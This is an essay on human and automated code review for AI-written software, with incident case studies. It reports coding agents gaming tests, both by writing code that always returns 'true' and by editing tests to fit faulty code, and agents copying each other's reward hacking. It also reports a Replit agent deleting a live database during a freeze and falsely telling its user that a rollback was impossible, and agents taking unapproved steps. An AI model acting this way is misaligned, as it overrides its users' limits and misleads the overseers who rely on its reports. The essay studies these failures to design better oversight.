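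Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* gives a more striking comparison that is worth much less. The software company, where AI alone approves 19% of changes, reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code and 5.39% of human-written ones. People may have kept the harder work for themselves. The comparison also concerns who wrote the code, so it can't show what happens when AI approves it. (The general evidence on AI reviewers belongs with pipelines in which no human reads the code.)

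Vercel's model sometimes labels risky changes as low-risk. It gave the high-risk label to 92% of security changes, so about 8% got the low-risk one. Two fixed rules catch some of these mistakes by requiring human review, whatever the label, for changes to certain protected files and for changes to 100 or more files.

### What reviewers do with the time they save

Risk-based review can improve on universal review only if people review the remaining changes more carefully. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6% to 27%. The visible warning may have prompted some of those comments. But the share of high-risk changes that reviewers approved with barely a glance stayed at about 12%. The only rollback linked to an incident during the experiment involved a change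 that the model had labelled high-risk and a person had reviewed and approved.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a five-week randomised trial at Meta. The trial covered the riskiest 5% of changes, 15,794 in all, and assigned an additional recommended reviewer to a random half. Authors who tried to land one of these changes without an expert's approval saw a warning, which they could bypass by giving a reason. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The time from publishing a change to landing it rose by only 0.45%.

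The trial randomly chose which changes got the extra reviewer, so the workflow very probably caused these differences. The trial did not measure incidents, so it is unknown whether the workflow prevented any. About 10% more of the changes ended up below the high-risk threshold, but an author can lower a score either by making the code safer or by rewriting it in a way that lowers the score without making it safer. Reviewers' active reading time rose by only 1%, even with the additional reviewer.

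A team can also use risk to direct reviewers' attention while still requiring a person to approve every change. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google where AI adds a guide to every pull request, explaining what changes, what might break and how risky it is. This prevents a harmful change from skipping human review, but it doesn't reduce the number of approvals.

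### Small changes that add up

A system that judges each change separately can miss what several changes do together. Suppose a shop's software checks the size of a refund in two places, and two pending changes each delete one check because the other makes it redundant. Each change looks like it only removes unnecessary code, but once both are merged, the software no longer checks the refund's size.

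Meta's daily caps and waiting period give people more chance to notice such a problem, and tests of the combined code might catch it, but no step in RADAR is designed to assess the joint effect of separate changes. Intercom's AI reviewer may make the problem more likely, because it rejects large changes and tells the author to break them up. The policy is still a good one, but someone should occasionally review all the changes made to a component over the past month.

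Small risks add up too. If one in 30,000 changes caused an incident, a company that landed 15,000 such changes a day would have an incident about every two days.

### Models that learn from reviewed code

Risk models also become outdated, because they are trained on past changes and software keeps evolving. *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?* (McIntosh and Kamei, 2018) studied 37,524 changes to two open-source systems and found that such models became considerably less accurate within a year of training. It recommends retraining on data from the last three months. Coding agents could make the problem worse. For instance, an author's experience with a file is a weaker predictor of risk if an agent wrote the code and the author only submitted it.

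Human reviewers also shaped the training data. The incidents that Abreu and colleagues used came from changes that had passed peer review. If reviewers were very good at catching one kind of mistake, such as a missing permission check, that mistake would rarely have caused an incident. The model would then give changes of this kind a low risk score, even though they were safe only because people reviewed them. Using the score to decide which changes can skip review could therefore remove review where it had worked best.

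Meta has partial safeguards. The AI reviewer checks the code itself for security flaws, regardless of the history. A runbook that causes an incident loses its clean 60-day record, and Meta can pause or permanently block it. These measures respond faster than annual retraining would, but the record and the blocks take effect only after an incident. The score for code also does not cover changes to settings, which Meta describes as another large source of incidents. Meta's separate models for settings changes are at an earlier stage of development.

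### Thresholds that loosen

Every change sent to a person annoys somebody immediately, while incidents are rare and may have several causes, so the pressure is mostly to loosen the threshold. Meta relaxed RADAR's threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and one part of the company effectively ignores the risk score for changes written by programs.

Adams and colleagues write that the relaxation did not make the system less safe. Their evidence is the same two ratios, a third and a fiftieth, calculated over all 535,290 changes. They do not compare incidents before and after the switch, or give a separate rate for the changes that only the looser threshold admitted. If those changes were several times as risky as the others, the average risk across all changes could still be low.

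Meta's other limits, including the excluded code, the AI review and the blocked runbooks, stay in place when a threshold changes. Vercel went further and decided in advance what would end its experiment, such as a revert rate above 5.1%, three times its usual level. That limit was generous, given that engineers reverted only 0.4% of the low-risk changes that people had reviewed. The software company Ona controls changes to its review process much as chemical plants do under management of change. Stark writes that Ona's head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the criteria or to the AI reviewer's instructions, and that replacing the AI model requires the same approval.

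Whoever approves a looser threshold needs to know how many harmful changes the current one lets through. Deming's rule likewise requires a factory that stops inspecting every part to keep inspecting enough of them to know that the process is stable, as SPC for Excel points out. A software company could send a random 1% of the changes that its system would have approved to careful human reviewers. For as many changes as RADAR landed, that would be about 3,300 reviews. If reviewers who catch half of all harmful changes found none, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 550 of the changes its system would have approved was harmful. It would also gain training data on the mistakes that reviewers catch, which incident records leave out.

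## Pipelines in which no human reads the code

Meta and Vercel still send their riskier changes to people for review. A team at StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can use a company's systems, sends no changes for human review, making it the software version of a dark factory. McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's chief technology officer, gives the team's two rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: people must not write code or review it.

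### StrongDM's software factory

The team started in July 2025 with three people and a ban on writing code by hand. Its agents made little progress until the team added tests, and the agents then cheated on them. A program that always returns "true" passes any test that only checks for "true". Agents could also edit a test to fit faulty code, because both were in the same codebase. Much of the method McCarthy published in February 2026 is a response to this cheating.

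People first specify what the software should do. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, points out that StrongDM released its own coding agent, Attractor, as three documents containing no code. Anyone who wants the program gives the documents to a coding agent, which writes the code.

The team also prepares scenarios, each describing something a user would do from start to finish. For example, a new accountant might ask for access to a payroll spreadsheet, get her manager's approval, and lose the access a week later. StrongDM often stores the scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents that write the code can't read them. This keeps the agents from tailoring their code to the scenarios, so their best chance of passing is to make the software work.

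The software has to work with outside services such as Slack, but thousands of test runs would exceed their usage limits and might break something. StrongDM therefore had agents build imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that answers requests as the real service would. The agents aimed for full compatibility with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that programmers use to connect to the real service. StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures too dangerous to stage on a live service.

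An AI model then judges whether each run would probably satisfy the user, and the satisfaction score is the share of runs that pass across all scenarios. If 40 scenarios run 25 times each and the model accepts 975 of the 1,000 runs, the score is 97.5%. But all 25 failures might come from one scenario, in which a dismissed employee should lose access and never does. A team would need a separate pass mark for scenarios like that, and McCarthy does not mention one.

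People still decide what to build, which scenarios matter and what score is good enough, but machines operate the gates that check code.

McCarthy advises teams that work this way to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and says the method would interest him far less at that price. The same money would buy ten human reviews a day at $100 each, although the AI spending also pays for writing the code.

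### What StrongDM and other teams report

Neither McCarthy nor Willison gives a satisfaction score, a defect count or an outage rate, and StrongDM doesn't seem to have published any since. Outsiders could at least read the code of CXDB, a program of about 32,000 lines that the team released and that stores agents' conversations. In the Hacker News thread *Building Attractor*, a commenter who seems to belong to the team thanked a critic for pointing out gaps in CXDB and promised to have agents work on them. The commenter also conceded that human experts could still beat the models in general. This one exchange is weak evidence about quality, but it suggests that a reader found problems the pipeline had left in place.

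Delinea, another security company, has since bought StrongDM. In March 2026, Delinea and Yubico announced a joint product for companies with software factories (Yubico, 2026). The product uses StrongDM's technology and requires a person to approve high-consequence steps, such as deployment to customers, with a physical security key. The announcement doesn't show that StrongDM's own team changed its method.

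HumanLayer, a company that helps programmers use coding agents, tried the same approach in July 2025 and gave it up. *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (Horthy, 2026), by the company's chief executive, draws on that attempt to describe what tends to go wrong. The agents couldn't solve a problem, and people had to search through code they had stopped reading three months earlier while the site was down and users were angry. HumanLayer now reviews code again, and people agree on the design before an agent starts, though small jobs still go straight to the agent.

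Few companies have gone as far as StrongDM. PostHog, which makes tools for analysing how people use software, reports in *Can software factories actually work?* that agents write about 70% of its pull requests and that people at least skim 80% or more of those. Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, announced in July 2026 that he no longer read his agents' code and relied on many tests and quality measures. He has since backed away from that set-up, according to Seemann's *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026).

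### The case for leaving code unread

The argument for these pipelines has four premises:

1. People can specify what they want.
2. Tests can show that the software does it.
3. Whatever checks the code does not share the writer's mistakes.
4. The team can find and reverse the remaining faults cheaply.

If all four hold, a human reader mostly adds delay. Seemann, who first reacted to Martin's announcement with disbelief, came to think that there is no obvious barrier to this. Reading code never caught every fault, so he compares a pipeline in which no one reads the code with the human process it would replace, not with perfection. He does not claim that AI already does better than that process.

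### Specifying what the software should do

Leaving the code unread is easiest to defend when the new software replaces an existing program, because the old program is a far more detailed specification than anyone could write. Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* describes how the company replaces decades-old systems. The company collects real and synthetic inputs, runs the old and new programs on them, and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, the agents have more work to do. People define the job at the start and accept the result at the end. The page is marketing and reports no results.

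A comparison of the old and new programs covers only the inputs that somebody collected. If the two programs agree on 30,000 typical inputs chosen at random, they could still disagree on as many as one in 10,000, at 95% confidence, and those might be the ones that matter at the end of the tax year. A new program that matches the old one will also reproduce its mistakes.

New software has no such model to copy. Seemann writes that the most common mistake in test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code it checks, is failing to think of a necessary test. Similarly, if no scenario covers an employee who changes departments, the agents have no reason to handle that case well. A human reviewer might think of the case while reading the code, but nobody knows how often that happens.

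Ease of change is even harder to specify. Horthy argues that AI companies train models on short tasks, rewarding them for passing the tests but not penalizing them for leaving the codebase in a worse state. The harm shows up months later, too late for the training to connect it with its cause. In his experience, agents begin to struggle with a codebase after three to six months of their own rapid work. He admits he can't prove that newer models have the same weakness, because no good benchmark measures it.

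Code structure matters less for a small tool like Attractor, because agents can easily rewrite a tangled program from its specification. But a product with thousands of customers also has behaviour that they rely on and nobody wrote down, so each rewrite risks changing something they need.

### What passing the tests shows

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied whether code that passes its tests is good enough to use. It paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests in a benchmark of real bug reports. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR concluded that they would not merge roughly half of the AI patches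 that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches were just untidy or ignored the project's conventions. That might not matter if nobody will read the code, unless Horthy is right that untidy code also slows agents down. Other patches failed to fix the reported problem or broke something else, which is direct evidence that the tests missed faults. The benchmark hides its tests from the agents, as StrongDM does with its scenarios. Hiding a test prevents an agent from writing code to fit it, but doesn't help detect faults in cases the test doesn't cover.

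METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human author can revise. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and current models are much stronger. StrongDM's scenarios also test the whole product, so they should catch some breakages that narrower tests miss.

A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, is an attempt to automate the maintainers' judgement. In Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, from June 2026, more than 20 maintainers defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch is checked against hidden tests and the maintainers' criteria, and scores zero if it fails any criterion they consider essential. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, found that the best models of the time struggled. The benchmark slightly strengthens the case for unread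 code, because it shows that a team can write down many of its standards and have a machine apply them.

Teams need to replace hidden scenarios regularly, because agents learn something about what a scenario checks each time they find out why it failed. After hundreds of rounds, the agents may have fitted the software to those scenarios almost as closely as if they had read them. A team can guard against this by keeping some scenarios for a final check and never sending their results back to the agents.

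### Why two models can share a blind spot

Suppose a specification says that managers may approve requests for access, but not whether they may approve their own. One model writes code that allows them to. A second model, which tests the code, is given the same specification and was trained on much of the same public code, and it accepts this behavior as correct. The software passes its tests even though any manager can approve their own access to the payroll.

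Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* criticises StrongDM's satisfaction score as circular, because the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. Human testers are useful partly because they make different mistakes from the code's author.

In an invented example, 40 of 50 faulty changes contain slips, such as an overlooked special case, and 10 contain misreadings of the specification. An AI checker catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misreadings, so it lets through 4 slips and 9 misreadings, or 26% of the faulty changes. If a second checker had the same overall catch rate but failed independently of the first, the two together would miss about three faults (26% of 26%). If the second checker is just as poor at catching misreadings, the two together miss between eight and nine faults, nearly all of them misreadings.

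A person who catches only 20% of the slips but half of the misreadings could replace the second checker. Alone, this reviewer would miss 37 of the 50 faults, far more than either AI checker. But the person and the first checker together would miss fewer than eight, slightly fewer than the two AI checkers together. A team that compares reviewers only by their individual catch rates could therefore reject the one who would catch the most faults that the first checker misses.

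Horthy doubts that AI reviewers can improve quality much, because a model that could recognise good code would probably have written it in the first place. But they can help more with ordinary faults than this suggests, because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it, for models as for people, and a reviewer that starts afresh is not tied to the writer's approach.

Teams can make the checker more independent. Using a model from another company may help catch mistakes peculiar to one model, though both models can still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Withholding the writer's explanations, as Anthropic does with its classifier for commands, prevents the checker from just accepting them. The most independent checks come from outside the models, such as Mechanical Orchard's old programs, records of what real customers did, or scenarios written by someone who knows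 the business. StrongDM's imitation services are only partly independent. If an agent builds one from incorrect documentation, the product can work with the copy and fail with the real service. The client libraries reduce this risk because other programmers already use them with the real service.

### What AI reviewers catch

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), Chowdhury and Ferdous studied review comments on coding agents' pull requests on GitHub. Projects merged 45% of the 281 pull requests on which only automated reviewers had commented, compared with 68% of the 1,176 on which only people had commented. Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude from this that AI reviewers can't replace people.

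The data don't support such a strong conclusion. A merge shows that someone wanted the change, not that it was correct, and a good reviewer may lower the merge rate by exposing faults. People also choose which pull requests to comment on, and probably ignore those that nobody needs. Pull requests without human comments were twice as likely to still be open, which is consistent with neglect as well as with poor reviewing.

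Chowdhury and Ferdous also blame noise. Of the 98 abandoned pull requests with only automated comments, 60% had few important comments. But they didn't examine the comments on merged pull requests in the same way, so noise may have been just as common there. The figures for 36 of the 98 came from GitHub's security scanner, which is not a general reviewer. An earlier analysis they cite supports their view better. In it, developers acted on 60% of human comments but at most 19% of those from AI reviewers.

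Anthropic's experience is more favourable. Osmani reports that the company runs an AI reviewer on nearly every pull request and that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before release.

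Those bugs had already got past the company's checks at the time, so the AI reviewer would have been a valuable addition. Whether it could replace people depends on how many of the bugs that people catch it would also catch. Suppose people catch 30 bugs and miss 30, and the AI reviewer would catch 10 of the ones they miss. To do as well as people alone, it would also have to catch at least 20 of the 30 that they catch. Anthropic's estimate doesn't cover the bugs that people catch, and a person there still approves what merges.

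### Agents that copy each other's cheating

StrongDM designed its pipeline to account for agents that cheat, but agents working in teams can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the test.

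One of OpenAI's models cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. If the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, which is strong evidence that an AI reader can catch cheating that tests reward. A pipeline without human readers should therefore still have something that reads the code. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheats, even though nearly all of them were labelled as rejected. Apparently the reviewer kept most of the bad code out, but agents still learned from the record how to write it.

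These percentages are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem contained a test that honest code could not pass. Cheating also varies by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a team should test its own models in its own pipeline.

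The experiments also suggest starting each job with a fresh agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. A team could also delete rejected cheats from the files that agents share. Cheating fell sharply when honest agents posted a warning about the faulty test, though most agents still cheated if the record showed that a cheat had been accepted.

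### Finding and reversing what gets through

Seemann separates faults that a company can put right, such as a wrongly calculated discount, from those it can't, such as a fatal dose of radiation. In the first case, the company fixes the code and compensates the customer. Osmani likewise expects teams to stop reading code at different speeds, depending on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss.

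By that standard, StrongDM chose a difficult product. If its software lets the wrong person into a database, there may be no alarm, and reverting the code can't recover data that person has copied. Testing with thousands of simulated users may make such a fault less likely, but no easier to reverse.

Slow discovery also makes a revert harder. A team that merges 40 changes a day and notices a faulty one three months later will have merged about 2,500 others in the meantime. Some of those may depend on the faulty change, so removing it could break them. HumanLayer's experience shows what happens if the agents can't resolve these dependencies.

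Leaving code unread works much better for small, repetitive jobs. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, describes Horthy's example of an agent that works each night on one kind of bad coding habit and opens one small pull request. A machine can check the result, and a mistake is easy to undo. Osmani would leave an agent's code unread only where the check takes few resources, runs often and is hard to fake. He would still have people read changes to logins, billing and the interfaces that other companies' software relies on.

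### Where a proof can replace reading

A formal proof covers every possible input, including those no test has tried. Suppose the online shop wants to be sure that no refund exceeds what the customer paid. Even after a million test orders pass, the next one could still fail. A programmer or an AI system can instead state the property mathematically and prove that the code has it for every possible order. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step of the proof.

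The checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake, however convincing it looks and whether a person or an AI system wrote it. This is the strongest answer to the problem of shared blind spots, and nobody has to read the code to know that it has the proven property.

Somebody still has to read the property, because a program that never refunds anything also satisfies "no refund exceeds what the customer paid", much as a program that always returns "true" passed StrongDM's early tests. The shop needs further properties, such as that a customer who returns everything gets the full price back. If an AI system writes these too, it can put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the properties, as happened with the controller program for the gripper.

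A proof also rests on assumptions, such as that the payment service behaves as documented, that the processor works correctly and that nobody changes the stored prices during a calculation. It doesn't cover speed, protection against attackers who measure how long a calculation takes, or whether the refund page makes sense to customers, unless someone states and proves those properties separately. Proofs are most useful for code with a short, stable definition of correctness, such as access rules, encryption and compilers, because a person can read a page of properties instead of thousands of lines of code. Most of what a company wants from a new shopping page is hard to state mathematically.

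### The three designs compared

The table compares the designs using the best available figures, which come from different companies and years. "Not measured" means there is no published figure for that question.

| | A person reviews every change | A person reviews only riskier changes | No person reads the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught before use | Not measured for modern review; Fagan's inspections found 82% of the known errors in one small program | The riskiest 10% of changes at Meta contained 42% of incidents; share that reviewers then catch not measured | Not measured for a whole pipeline; Anthropic's AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents |
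| Delay | Median under four hours at Google in 2014–16 | Median review time 35% lower at Meta for changes its system handled | No wait for a person; time to run scenarios not measured |
| Cost | 3.2 hours of reviewing a week per developer at Google | Load per reviewer at Vercel fell from 13 changes a week to just over five | At least $1,000 a day per engineer is StrongDM's advice, including writing the code |
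| Cost per fault caught | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Reversing a fault | Revert, then repair by someone who may remember the change; repair time not measured | The same for reviewed changes; for others, someone may have to read the code first; repair time not measured | Revert, then repair by agents, or by people who must first learn the code; repair time not measured |
| Who understands the code | Author and reviewer, if they read it; how well not measured | People know the riskier parts best; how well not measured | People know the specification and scenarios, and perhaps nobody knows the code; not measured |

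A two-stage trial could fill most of the gaps. In the first stage, researchers would plant real faults in new AI-written changes, using both faults that reviewers had caught and faults that had reached customers. They would send every change through all three designs, with different reviewers for each design, and remove the faults before anything merged. As in the Knapp test, each fault would go through each design several times to give a probability of detection. A planted fault would count even if every person missed it, which would avoid the Knapp test's bias towards defects that people can see.

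Reliably distinguishing a 40% catch rate from a 50% one would take about 390 faults per design. The faults should also be rare, since people miss a larger share of faults when they seldom see them. With one fault in every 50 changes, each design would need about 19,500 changes, so several companies would have to take part. The researchers would also record false alarms, delays and costs.

The second stage would measure how well teams understand and repair their code. Companies would randomly assign 30 similar products, whose faults are easy to undo, to the three designs for a year. Every three months, researchers would copy each product, have the same agents build the same new features in the copy, and time the team as it found and repaired a planted fault. They would also question the team about how the code works. An eight-week trial would be too short, because HumanLayer's trouble came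 after about three months.

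## Would a gate have prevented known failures?

Nobody has run such a trial, but companies and regulators have published detailed accounts of some expensive failures. To judge whether a gate would have prevented one, it helps to ask what changed, which gates existed, what a reviewer could have seen, and what stopped the damage. Coding agents played no part in the failures at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike or in the AWS outage of October 2025, so they are a useful comparison for incidents involving AI tools.

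### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US securities regulator (SEC), the fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

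Knight was adding code to this program for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that began that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the function on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades, so Power Peg would no longer stop once it had filled an order, and nobody retested it after the change.

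From 27 July, Knight copied the new code onto its eight servers, a few at a time, and a technician missed one. On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Knight did not require a second technician to check the deployment. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and averted the losses. This is plausible because the checker would only have had to compare the versions on eight servers. By the cost rule for reviews, a $100 check that catches half of such mistakes pays for itself if the chance of a loss this large is above about one in 2.3 million. A colleague reviewing the new code would probably have approved it, because it worked on every server where Knight installed it.

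Copying the code in stages didn't help either. Orders with the reused flag apparently didn't arrive until the scheme began, so the earlier days didn't test how the code handled them.

Knight also had warnings. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, and Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

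Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. At the average rate those positions grew, an interlock with an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the trading within about a second, faster than any human approver could have reacted.

While the orders were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This switched on Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. Reverting to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works under current conditions, and here the earlier version was causing the problem. Disconnecting the system from the market would have been better, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that.

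### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that caused such crashes. The update contained patterns for recognising attacks, which CrowdStrike released without the staged rollout it used for program code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program went first to the company's own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

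CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the program since February. The definition of one type of pattern listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Every test used a wildcard, which accepts any value, for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. A pattern in the July update required a specific value for that input, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

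CrowdStrike had an automated gate, a validator that checked every pattern before release, but it relied on the same wrong definition and expected 21 items. A human reviewer would probably have consulted that definition too and approved the pattern. Someone who compared the definition with the program in February could have noticed the mismatch, but a single test with a specific value in the last field would have found it more reliably.

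CrowdStrike says it was confident in the update because of a test in March, its trust in the validator, and the success of four earlier patterns of this type. Four successes in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 53%, and none of the four patterns had used the twenty-first field.

CrowdStrike reverted the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that came online later but didn't fix those that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July to bring about 99% of the Windows installations back online. A staged rollout would have been the best protection, because the first computers to receive the update would have crashed at once, before it went any further. CrowdStrike has since started releasing such updates in stages, with a wait and a check between them.

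### An address that software deleted

At AWS, software routinely made changes without anyone's approval, and it made the harmful change the same way. Programs find Amazon's database service DynamoDB by looking up its network address in DNS, the internet's directory. AWS updates these addresses often as it adds machines and replaces failed ones. One program writes plans for the addresses, and three copies of another apply them.

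AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the failure late on 19 October 2025. Before a copy of the software applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. One copy made this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second copy deleted as out of date. This removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in Northern Virginia, and the software could not repair the damage.

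The check was a machine gate, and it failed because the situation changed between the approval and the action. Human approvals can also become outdated. A colleague who approves a pull request on Monday may not know what else the team merges before it goes live on Thursday.

A person could not have approved every plan, since services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of these records. The delayed plan would also have looked harmless, because it was good when the software wrote it. A code reviewer might have noticed that the check could go stale, but the failure needed an unlikely combination of timings that is hard to foresee. A second check immediately before the change would have been more useful, as would a rule that software may never delete the plan in use.

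Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began. By then, the system that manages AWS's rented servers had fallen too far behind to catch up, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Later that morning, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service until engineers switched off that automation too.

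The whole event lasted about 14.5 hours by AWS's account and over 15 according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), which lists Slack and Snapchat among the services affected. AWS disabled the address software worldwide until it could fix the flaw. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, cites the outage as a warning against blaming AI for every failure, because its published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code.

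### Agents with the power to delete

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports, based on his social media posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change.

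The freeze seems to have been only an instruction. The agent could still delete the database, so the freeze was not a gate. An approval prompt before the deletion might have worked. People approve most dangerous commands in a long series of prompts, but Lemkin had just forbidden all changes, so any request would have surprised him. Restricted access would have been safer, because an agent that can reach only a practice copy of a database cannot delete the real one, even if nobody is paying attention.

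A fast rollback saved the data. The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered everything, according to Vanlightly. The Stack notes that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that covered databases. It is therefore unwise to rely on an agent that has caused a failure for advice about what can be repaired.

Amazon had a similar incident in December 2025, though the company disputes press accounts of it. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro fix a problem in a system that shows AWS customers their costs. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. The newspaper's sources said Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, and that the engineers did not need the second person's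 approval that is normally required. They also described an earlier disruption involving another of Amazon's AI tools.

Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning wrongly set access permissions, and that any other tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But in the Financial Times article, Amazon had said that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Most likely, a second incident took place but customers never noticed it.

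The two sides largely agree on prevention. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, whether one calls it an AI error or a user error. A second person might also have stopped it, because "delete and recreate" is easy to understand and prompts a reviewer to ask who is using the system. Amazon evidently saw some value in this, since it later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

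Agents can also exceed their instructions even when their permissions are set correctly. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission for steps nobody had approved.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's online shop had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one of them, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours.

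The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had announced in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw two versions of a document for the meeting. The earlier one listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was deleted before the meeting.

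Amazon denied most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims. The company told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague's sign-off.

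According to other internal documents reported by Business Insider, Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders after shoppers saw wrong delivery times on 2 March. An internal review named the company's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors, according to the report quoted in *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon then announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

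In both accounts, therefore, an AI tool played a part in one incident. Amazon also said the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is harder to accept because the engineer acted on an AI tool's wrong advice. The company can fairly say that the engineer should have checked the advice and that its systems should have limited the damage, but those failures were additional causes.

The dispute about the sign-off rule seems never to have been settled in public. If the two reviews applied to every change to a critical system, whether a person or AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users while tightening approval for everyone. That would not explain why the briefing note singled out junior and mid-level engineers. Perhaps Amazon proposed the rule and then dropped it, or applied it only to some teams. In October 2026 Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers.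 *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) summarises the guideline's message as caring about the outcome and not about which tools an engineer uses. A company with no separate rule for AI-assisted work might well say this, but the summary doesn't show what engineers had to do in March.

It is also doubtful that the reported rule would have prevented the outages. If the engineer on 2 March read the AI tool's advice and then made the change by hand, there was no AI-written code to send to a senior colleague, and the rule would have applied only if someone had first decided that advice counts as assistance. However, a senior engineer who saw the change might have known that the wiki was out of date.

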